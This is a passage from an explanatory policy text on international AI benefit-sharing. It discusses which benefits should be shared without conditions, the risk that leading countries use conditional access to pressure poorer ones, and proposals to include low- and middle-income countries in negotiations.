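Some benefits should be shared without conditions, because withholding them would endanger everyone. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber-defence and for detecting dangerous diseases, and point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space. Safety research that does little to increase AI capabilities also belongs in this group.

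### Making poor countries buy access

Conditional benefits could also force countries with little influence to accept rules written by others in return for help with development. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A leading country could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. It could also provide AI on generous terms until a recipient's economy and public services depended on it, then threaten to cut it off.

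In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing to reinforce American and Chinese dominance if it continues on its present course. As a precedent, they note that developing countries have provided genetic material for medical research but have not usually received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. Many developing countries have also gained little from space technology, despite the UN's call for space exploration to benefit everyone.

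Poorer countries are less able to refuse conditions attached to AI cooperation. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading AI model through its developer's programming interface cost about $18 a month, according to Dennis and colleagues. That was about 17 per cent of monthly output per head in Ethiopia but a small fraction of average income in the United States. Prices have been falling, but a condition that is a minor inconvenience for a rich country can still be nearly compulsory for a poor one.

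Supporters of conditions could reply that an AI catastrophe would harm poor countries too, and that unrestricted sharing could make one more likely. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) accept part of this argument in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*. They propose redistributing AI's economic gains and helping to build local capacity, while also taking measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The dispute is then mainly about which benefits need conditions and who gets to set them.

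Dennis and colleagues recommend including low- and middle-income countries in the negotiations and immediately providing low-risk benefits, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for health care or farming. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, so many people could not use more ambitious benefits. Giving recipient countries a vote could also improve compliance, since governments are more likely to defend rules they helped to write. But including many more voters could also weaken those rules.

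Applying conditions more narrowly would avoid much of the unfairness. A safety condition makes sense for a country that wants thousands of advanced chips or a model it could turn into a weapon, because its conduct affects everyone's risk. It makes much less sense for a country that wants a tool to diagnose tuberculosis and has no means of building advanced AI. Requiring that country to support the leader's AI policy first would gain the leader a vote at the UN without making anyone safer.
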